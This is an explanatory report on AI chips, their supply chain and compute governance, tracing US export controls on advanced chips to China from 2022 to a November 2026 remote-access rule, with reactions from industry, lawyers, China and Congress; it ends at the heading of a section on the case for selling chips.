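# The global competition for AI chips and the governance of computing power

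## What AI chips are, who makes them and why governments can control them

An AI chip is a processor designed for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example; AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei design others. AI companies run thousands of these chips in data centres. The computing power they supply, usually shortened to "compute", is one of the main inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips, the memory they use or the machines needed to manufacture them, and almost all of those firms are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

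Since 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. China has spent heavily on its own replacements, and other governments subsidise factories, buy computing power or host it. Some researchers propose using chips to enforce international limits on AI. Influencing AI through the chips it runs on is called compute governance. Whether any of it can work depends first on what the chips do, who can make them, how to count them, and how far one country's law applies to them abroad.

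### What an AI chip does

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and running it consists mostly of multiplying grids of numbers together. The basic step, called a multiply-accumulate, is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first used to draw video-game scenes, suits this work far better than a conventional processor because its thousands of simple cores carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia adapted the design to AI. In 2017 the company added tensor cores, circuits that process a small grid of numbers in a single operation. Each first-generation tensor core could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in every clock cycle, a total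 of 64 multiply-accumulates.

AI calculations can also use less precise numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs less circuitry to multiply, so a chip can do more 16-bit operations per second. The newest chips can use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. A chip's quoted speed therefore means little unless the bit length is given.

The cores get the numbers they process from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. This gap matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip then has to read the weights repeatedly and is often idle until they arrive.

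### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. Engineers lay out the billions of transistors in each chip with specialised software, most of which comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs above 90 per cent. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the American firm Broadcom, and Amazon has a line called Trainium.

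Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Chip factories also need equipment to deposit, etch and inspect each layer, which they buy largely from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

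The factory usually belongs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC of Taiwan makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. South Korea's Samsung is a distant second, and China's leading foundry is SMIC. TSMC cannot expand quickly because a new plant takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Its 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest Nvidia and Google chips, have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025. The nanometre figures are generation names, and smaller means newer. TSMC's first plant in Arizona already makes 4-nanometre chips, and customers have booked all the output of its planned fourth plant there, although construction has not begun.

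Memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In the 1990s there were more than twenty significant producers, but repeated gluts bankrupted most of them. Wary of another glut, the three survivors cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when memory was losing money, and were then short of factories when AI demand took off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) worsens the shortage because each gigabyte uses three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

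Packaging then joins the processor and memory on one base. The dominant method, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), is also TSMC's. Packaging was the tightest constraint on AI chip production in 2023. It has eased since, but CNAS reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million because of packaging constraints.

Finally, manufacturers mount the chips in servers, typically with eight H100s in each. Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work, along with Dell and Supermicro in the United States. The supply chain widens at this stage. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation estimates who owns the world's chips, notes that a significant share of Nvidia's hardware reaches customers through server makers and other intermediaries. A government that wants to know where each chip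 ended up therefore has to deal with a great many companies, rather than the few it would deal with to limit how many chips exist.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and other institutions, argued that compute is easier to govern than any other input to AI. It is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, they wrote, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Their ratings, shown below, are judgements rather than measurements.

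| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Large AI computing facilities are easier to detect than datasets or training algorithms, which can be stored on a few drives. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered a 20,000-chip H100 cluster that Amazon's cloud business had announced. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, it would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet, spread over several sites, had a capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), or roughly the demand of 1.5 million American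 homes. Facilities on this scale need permits and power connections, and they are visible from orbit.

An owner can make a data centre harder to detect by putting it underground or inside another industrial building, at some cost. An inspector who finds one still learns little about what its computers are doing, since most large data centres run a mix of AI and other work. If developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites, detection will become even harder.

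Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Chip time taken by one user is also unavailable to anyone else. Neither is true of data and algorithms once they are published, because copying them is nearly free and withdrawing the original leaves the copies in circulation. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Trained models are similarly easy to copy. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running a single copy takes far fewer, so controlling compute is much less effective at limiting a model's use once its weights have leaked or its developer has released them.

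Chips are also easy to quantify. Officials can count them, and each type has a published speed, memory size and bandwidth. The number of words in a dataset is a poor guide to how much a model will learn from it, and an algorithm's value becomes clear only when someone runs it. People are even harder to quantify, and Sastry and colleagues point out that civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track or direct researchers.

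The supply of advanced chips is concentrated because it depends on ASML and TSMC, whereas data comes from the whole internet and a large labelling industry, and new algorithms come from researchers in many places. This concentration gives governments most of their leverage, but it is also the property most likely to change. Chip design has already become less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, and most of it came from Google's own TPUs rather than Nvidia chips. But TSMC also makes the TPUs, so competition among designers has not reduced dependence on the foundry or on the equipment and memory makers that supply it. Government controls might reduce that dependence in time. Sastry and colleagues list evasion and "decoupling", the building of separate supply chains, among the risks of their own proposal.

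### Measuring a chip

A rule that restricts powerful chips has to define power. The US measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, set out the formula in the Federal Register (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. Datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the manufacturer's advertised speed. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

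Multiplying by the bit length stops a seller from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed at another precision. The H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its score is about the same at both. If a chip's scores differ between precisions, the highest one counts. The formula also uses only "dense" performance. Nvidia's chips can skip some of the zeros in a suitably arranged grid, which doubles the advertised speed, and using that figure gives a TPP twice the correct value.

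To add up a whole country's chips, researchers use a different unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

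Both measures describe only a chip's rated speed at arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP, but its memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second compared with the H100's 3.35, which makes it the better chip for running large models. The measures also leave out the quality of the software and how fast chips exchange data, which matters when thousands of them work on one model. Nvidia has spent almost two decades on CUDA, the programming framework for its chips, so a rival chip with equal ratings may perform much worse in practice. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

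Measuring capacity by rated compute alone can produce a large error. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running collection of its findings, includes a November 2026 comparison of rated compute with an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. In one year, the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. BIS has also adjusted its approach, with a January 2026 rule that limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

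### Who holds the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of some 5 million H100s, which implies a world total of around 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling.

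The owners and users of AI chips are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud providers. In December 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. By these estimates, OpenAI alone was using more compute than all Chinese companies combined had legally bought.

The Chinese share covers only legally acquired chips, so it leaves out smuggled ones. It also leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Smuggling is hard to measure, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (April 2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the legal stock would raise China's share of the world total from about 5 per cent to roughly 9, and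 adding the top of the range would raise it to about 13. Either would be a large increase for China but would make little difference to the ranking. There is no comparable figure here for rented compute, which could matter as much as smuggling.

Counting AI compute by location instead of by owner gives different national shares, since an American company may well build data centres in Malaysia or Norway. Epoch AI used customs and production records to track the chips, and reported in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

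Epoch AI estimates all these figures from company accounts, analysts' reports and media stories. The ownership data cover five chip families, from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI counts a chip when its vendor books the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches it on. The figures also go out of date quickly, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, about a tenth of all the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2025.

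### How an export licence works, and how US rules reach foreign chips

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular place, buyer or use. In the American system, the seller first looks up the item on a control list, where advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Some sales need no licence, and some qualify for a standing exception. For the rest, the seller applies to BIS, which decides with other agencies. Anyone who ships a controlled chip from one foreign country to another has the same duties.

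An export license application's chances depend heavily on which review policy applies. Under a "presumption of denial", refusal is almost certain, as the law firm Fenwick explains, while "case-by-case review" offers a real chance of approval but no guarantee. BIS can move a product from one policy to the other without changing the control list. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China to case-by-case review. To qualify, an applicant must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips match the application. The rule took effect the day it was published. The export control statute exempts such changes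 from the usual public comment period, which is one reason chip policy can change so abruptly.

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so US export licensing would have little force if it covered only goods shipped from the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain items made abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall under US export law in two ways. It may be the direct product of certain American technology or software, meaning that it was produced using that technology or software. Or it may come from a plant that is itself such a product, and a plant counts if even one essential piece of its equipment, such as a testing machine, is a direct product of that technology or software.

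Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. The chip meets the rule's first test, which concerns how a product is made, because the foundry etches the wafers on machines built with American technology. The second test is about the destination. Under the advanced computing version of the rule, the chip meets this test if the parties know it is going to one of a list of countries that includes China, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which also includes China. The order meets both tests, so the foundry needs a licence from Washington to deliver the chip, even though the chip has never been in the United States and the customer has never dealt with an American. The foundry would still need a licence if it sent the chip to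 the customer's subsidiary in Singapore, because the parent company is in China.

BIS's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), lists a dozen such rules, including ones for supercomputers in China, chipmaking equipment and companies BIS has blacklisted by name. Foreign manufacturers comply largely because they cannot run a modern plant without American tools and cannot risk losing them. A plant that used no American technology would fall outside these rules.

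## The case for keeping advanced chips from China, and the American rules

The United States has used this reach mainly against China. The officials, legislators, researchers and AI companies who defend the policy argue that the most advanced AI has military and intelligence uses, that building and running it takes large amounts of compute, and that the United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips. If so, they say, withholding the chips preserves an American lead in a technology that could decide wars.

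### The argument, premise by premise

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the official military argument in the preamble to its newest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS argues that, with enough computing power, a hostile state could train models that help it develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage and cyberattacks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation.

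Public records show that the Chinese military has wanted American chips, though the known quantities are small. *Silicon Twist* (2022), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 97 AI chips in 24 contracts from 2020 by Chinese army units and state-owned defence companies. American firms had designed nearly all of the chips. Purchases continued after the United States imposed controls. Reuters reported in January 2024 that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which the US government had blacklisted over its military ties, bought six Nvidia A100 chips in May 2023 to train a model.

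Six chips, or even 97, are too few to train a leading model. The true figures may be much higher, since classified purchases would not appear in public tenders, but the evidence about models is stronger. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies referred to models from DeepSeek, a commercial AI company in Hangzhou. If the army gets its AI from companies like DeepSeek, chips sold to those companies help the army even if it never buys any itself.

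This is also the usual reason for restricting a whole country instead of a list of military buyers. Washington tried the narrower approach first. In 2015 it stopped Intel from supplying processors to four Chinese supercomputing centres that it linked to nuclear weapons work. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defended the change in *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies share technology with the armed forces. Allen argued that if an American seller cannot tell civilian customers from military ones, only a control that covers both is effective.

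Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for the compute premise in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to the best American ones at a seemingly low cost, and many commentators concluded that chips no longer mattered much. Amodei replied that companies spend the savings from cheaper training on training better models, so they don't buy fewer chips. He estimated that building an AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. Supporters of the controls also cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and that money had never been the problem.

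The supply premise is the easiest to check today. Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, which depends on ASML's machines, and Chinese companies legally own only about 5% of the world's AI compute. It is much less certain how long the premise will hold, because each restriction gives Chinese buyers another reason to fund their own supply.

Supporters of the controls disagree about what the lead is for. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, a goal with no obvious stopping point. Amodei was more concerned with timing. If China cannot obtain millions of chips in the years when AI becomes extremely capable, the United States and its allies might take a temporary lead and then make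 it last, because AI systems would help to build better ones. A two-year delay could be decisive if Amodei is right, but would matter much less if AI improves military power only gradually.

The policy has support in both parties. John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, have used their positions on the House select committee on China to press for tighter controls. Senators as far apart politically as Tom Cotton and Elizabeth Warren have also pressed for them. Anthropic has been the most insistent supporter among AI companies. OpenAI also told the White House in March 2025 that it favoured a system of country tiers that excluded China.

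### October 2022: the first limits and the chips designed around them

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and the new H100, to China. A general rule followed on 7 October. It covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

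Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met both of two thresholds. The first was an arithmetic speed score of 4,800, calculated much as total processing performance (TPP) is now. BIS evidently set it just below the score of the A100, which does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores 4,992. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the A100's speed.

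Nvidia responded by slowing the connection between chips. Its A800, made for China, had the A100's arithmetic speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, with its connection cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that did arithmetic as fast as the ones Washington had banned. A slower connection matters in large training runs, where thousands of chips constantly share results, but skilled engineers can work around much of the loss. DeepSeek did so when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

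### October 2023: total performance and performance density

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. It kept the speed test, now called TPP, and added a test of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.

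BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from assembling a powerful system out of smaller chips. If the only limit were a TPP of 4,800, a company refused one chip with a TPP of 5,100 could buy three with a TPP of 1,700 each and get the same total performance. The smaller chips would have the same performance per square millimetre, so a density limit could still cover them. The thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centres were as follows.

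| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Licence required, unless BIS clears the sale after advance notice |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Licence required, unless BIS clears the sale after advance notice |

The A800 and H800 far exceeded the limit in the table's first row. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit within the table's limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the last row would have covered it. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's rated arithmetic speed. BIS had not restricted memory speed, however, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, at 4 terabytes per second, which makes the chip useful for answering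 users' queries.

Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a particular limit, the department would control the new chip the next day. But the government did not require a licence for one such chip, the H20, until April 2025, under President Trump. His administration then changed course and allowed sales. In January 2026 BIS moved some chips more powerful than the H20, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

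The 2023 package also extended the controls to more countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade law firm's summary, lists a licence requirement with a presumption of denial for Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The package also made the rules depend on where a buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered, so a Chinese company could no longer take delivery through a foreign subsidiary, though it could still rent chips abroad from another company.

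### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last chip rule would have governed sales to almost every country. BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the framework's central provision as a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips and the products that contain them. Exceptions to the requirement divided the world into three tiers.

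The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, were in the top tier and could buy chips with few limits. China and the other arms-embargoed countries were in the bottom tier, with almost no access. All other countries were in the middle tier. BIS capped licensed imports by companies without special approval at 790 million TPP per middle-tier country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the country's cap. Cloud companies from the top tier could apply for approval to build beyond the caps if they kept at least three-quarters of their AI compute in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

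The caps were meant to limit both smuggling and renting. A cap on Malaysia's chip imports, for example, would limit how many chips could end up in China or serve Chinese customers, whatever the companies involved intended. BIS also put a control on trained models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that this covered the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations.

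The scheme mostly burdened countries that had done nothing wrong. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier, and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier. Nvidia and several governments objected strongly. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to an update to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS promised a replacement.

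The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for the next eighteen months, but nobody enforced it. Exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, because the rule had also restated some older BIS guidance. Chinese companies could still rent as much computing power abroad as they could find.

### November 2026: licences for data centres with Chinese customers

Renting was legal because of how BIS had long interpreted "export". In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received the results of a calculation, and no controlled item crossed a border. This interpretation made little difference when most customers were renting web servers, but by 2026 a Chinese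 developer could train a model in Johor on chips that nobody could lawfully have shipped to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence", under an executive order.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), could not recall another BIS rule that BIS had not written.

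The rule still requires a licence for hardware. Some news reports described it as treating remote access as an export, but it is narrower than that, and Wiley's lawyers think it leaves some of the old interpretation in place. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing a significant amount of compute to companies that are based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is. In export law "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS will decide applications case by case.

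"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. In H100s, the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

These chips would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw about one megawatt before cooling. It takes fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 does about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold. Nvidia also sells a version of this generation in racks of 72 chips, and each chip has a TPP of about 40,000. Four racks have a total TPP of 11.5 million, and adding a fifth would require a licence.

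The threshold is tiny by the standards of the leading companies. OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on its H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed, so a company with 760 such chips could repeat that run in about five months. The threshold would therefore keep a Chinese developer from training a current leading model in one foreign data centre, but would still leave room to train a capable model from two years ago and run plenty of experiments.

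A developer might try to get around such a limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten places, so the rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities joined by a network so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten unconnected sites under ten owners would apparently count separately, although it would be hard to train one large model across them.

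The licence requirement also applies to chips that are already abroad. Suppose an operator in Norway bought 5,000 H100s for European customers and later rents 600 of them to a company in Hangzhou. Those 600 chips total 9.5 million TPP, and the operator needs no licence. If the tenant rents 200 more, the total passes 12 million and the operator needs a licence from Washington, even though no chip has moved. The operator would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had never dealt with an American exporter. It also could not rely on the *de minimis* exception, which normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a little controlled American content.

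Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold on the day of publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they could not buy more chips. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had about a month to arrive.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next, because it does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose recommender systems need a great deal of compute. It also looks hard to police, because the same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day, and a data centre's owner often cannot see what a tenant's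 programs are doing.

### Five countries, foundries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending any quantity of advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the commerce secretary can add others after consultation. BIS warned that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence rules or a lower status in the American export control system.

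The five-country requirement does not apply to chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one. Microsoft would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP in that data centre to a Chinese developer, because the exclusion does not cover the rule on Chinese customers. The Diffusion Rule would have put all five countries in the middle tier and capped their imports. They now have no cap, but their own companies need Washington's approval for every purchase, which gives American cloud companies a clear advantage over them.

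The November rule also tightened a measure aimed at foundries. A foundry cannot always tell from a design what a chip is for, and a Chinese company might order AI chips through an intermediary. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any chip made on an advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The presumption did not apply if BIS had approved or authorised the designer. Otherwise, a trusted foundry or packager could overcome it by attesting, for example, that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The 2026 rule leaves fewer of these options for designers that are based, or have parent companies, in countries that need a licence for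 AI chips. A start-up in Singapore that designs chips for cars may now find it harder to get them made in Taiwan.

BIS formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the legal basis for controlling chips made in Taiwan did not change.

### Objections from lawyers and industry

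Morrison Foerster's lawyers object most to what the rule implies about past deals. In it, BIS makes several assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access, and the firm calls these assertions "significant but contestable". For almost 18 years, operators could point to published BIS opinions that renting out computing power was not an export. If BIS now maintains that some of those arrangements were already unlawful, companies could face penalties for deals they made on its advice. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients might expose them to legal action.

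Companies have limited means of challenging the rule because the export control statute exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on court review of agency decisions. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster advises companies to use their comments to question the threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres. The firm also says an operator with sites in several countries might have to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would undo much of the efficiency of running them all as one system.

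Industry has gone further than the rule requires. Sellers of Nvidia chips have told smaller cloud companies that they will supply nothing if any capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). BIS permits up to 12 million TPP, but a seller that guesses wrong about a customer's tenants could break the law, and while chips are scarce it loses little business by ruling out Chinese tenants altogether.

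*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rule's commercial effects. It cites a report that Nvidia told the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in the region that they will not deliver even existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are said to be trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for such projects on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is one firm's count after little more than two weeks, and some of the delayed business may move to American companies or to countries outside the five.

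People who want tighter controls also object that an export rule does not cover chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. They think Chinese developers will adapt to the rule by training their models in China and running them for users overseas.

### China's response

China responded on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual term for American law applied outside America. It fits this rule, under which a Norwegian landlord needs US permission to take on a Chinese tenant. Guo rejected the national-security rationale and accused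 the United States of trying to suppress China's high-tech industries.

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), argued that the restrictions departed from an understanding between the two countries' presidents. The spokesperson promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, without naming any, and asked for the dispute to be settled by consultation. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, noted that a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump was only days away, which gave both governments a reason to bargain over the rule. An agency can withdraw an interim rule as quickly as it issued it, which is one reason members of Congress want to put the controls into law.

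### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act addresses the same gap as the November rule, but more directly. BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the export, re-export and transfer of items, and BIS had concluded that renting out computing power was none of these. The bill, sponsored by the Republican congressman Mike Lawler, would add remote access to the list. BIS could then require licences for the service itself, without tying the requirement to a shipment of chips or a change in their use. This would give the policy a firmer legal basis, and could also allow BIS to cover data centres inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out.

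The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not passed it by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending, along with the MATCH Act, which is about chipmaking equipment.

Other bills concern sales of the chips themselves. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a means of verifying their location. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the 2025 defence bill, but negotiators removed it from the final text that December, after Nvidia lobbied against it.

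## The case for selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, also wants an American lead in AI, but he thinks selling chips to China would help keep it. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best off when the world's AI runs on American technology. He added that the United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser when the policy changed in 2025, similarly measured success by the share of the world that uses American chips and models.

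### Why sales might protect an American lead

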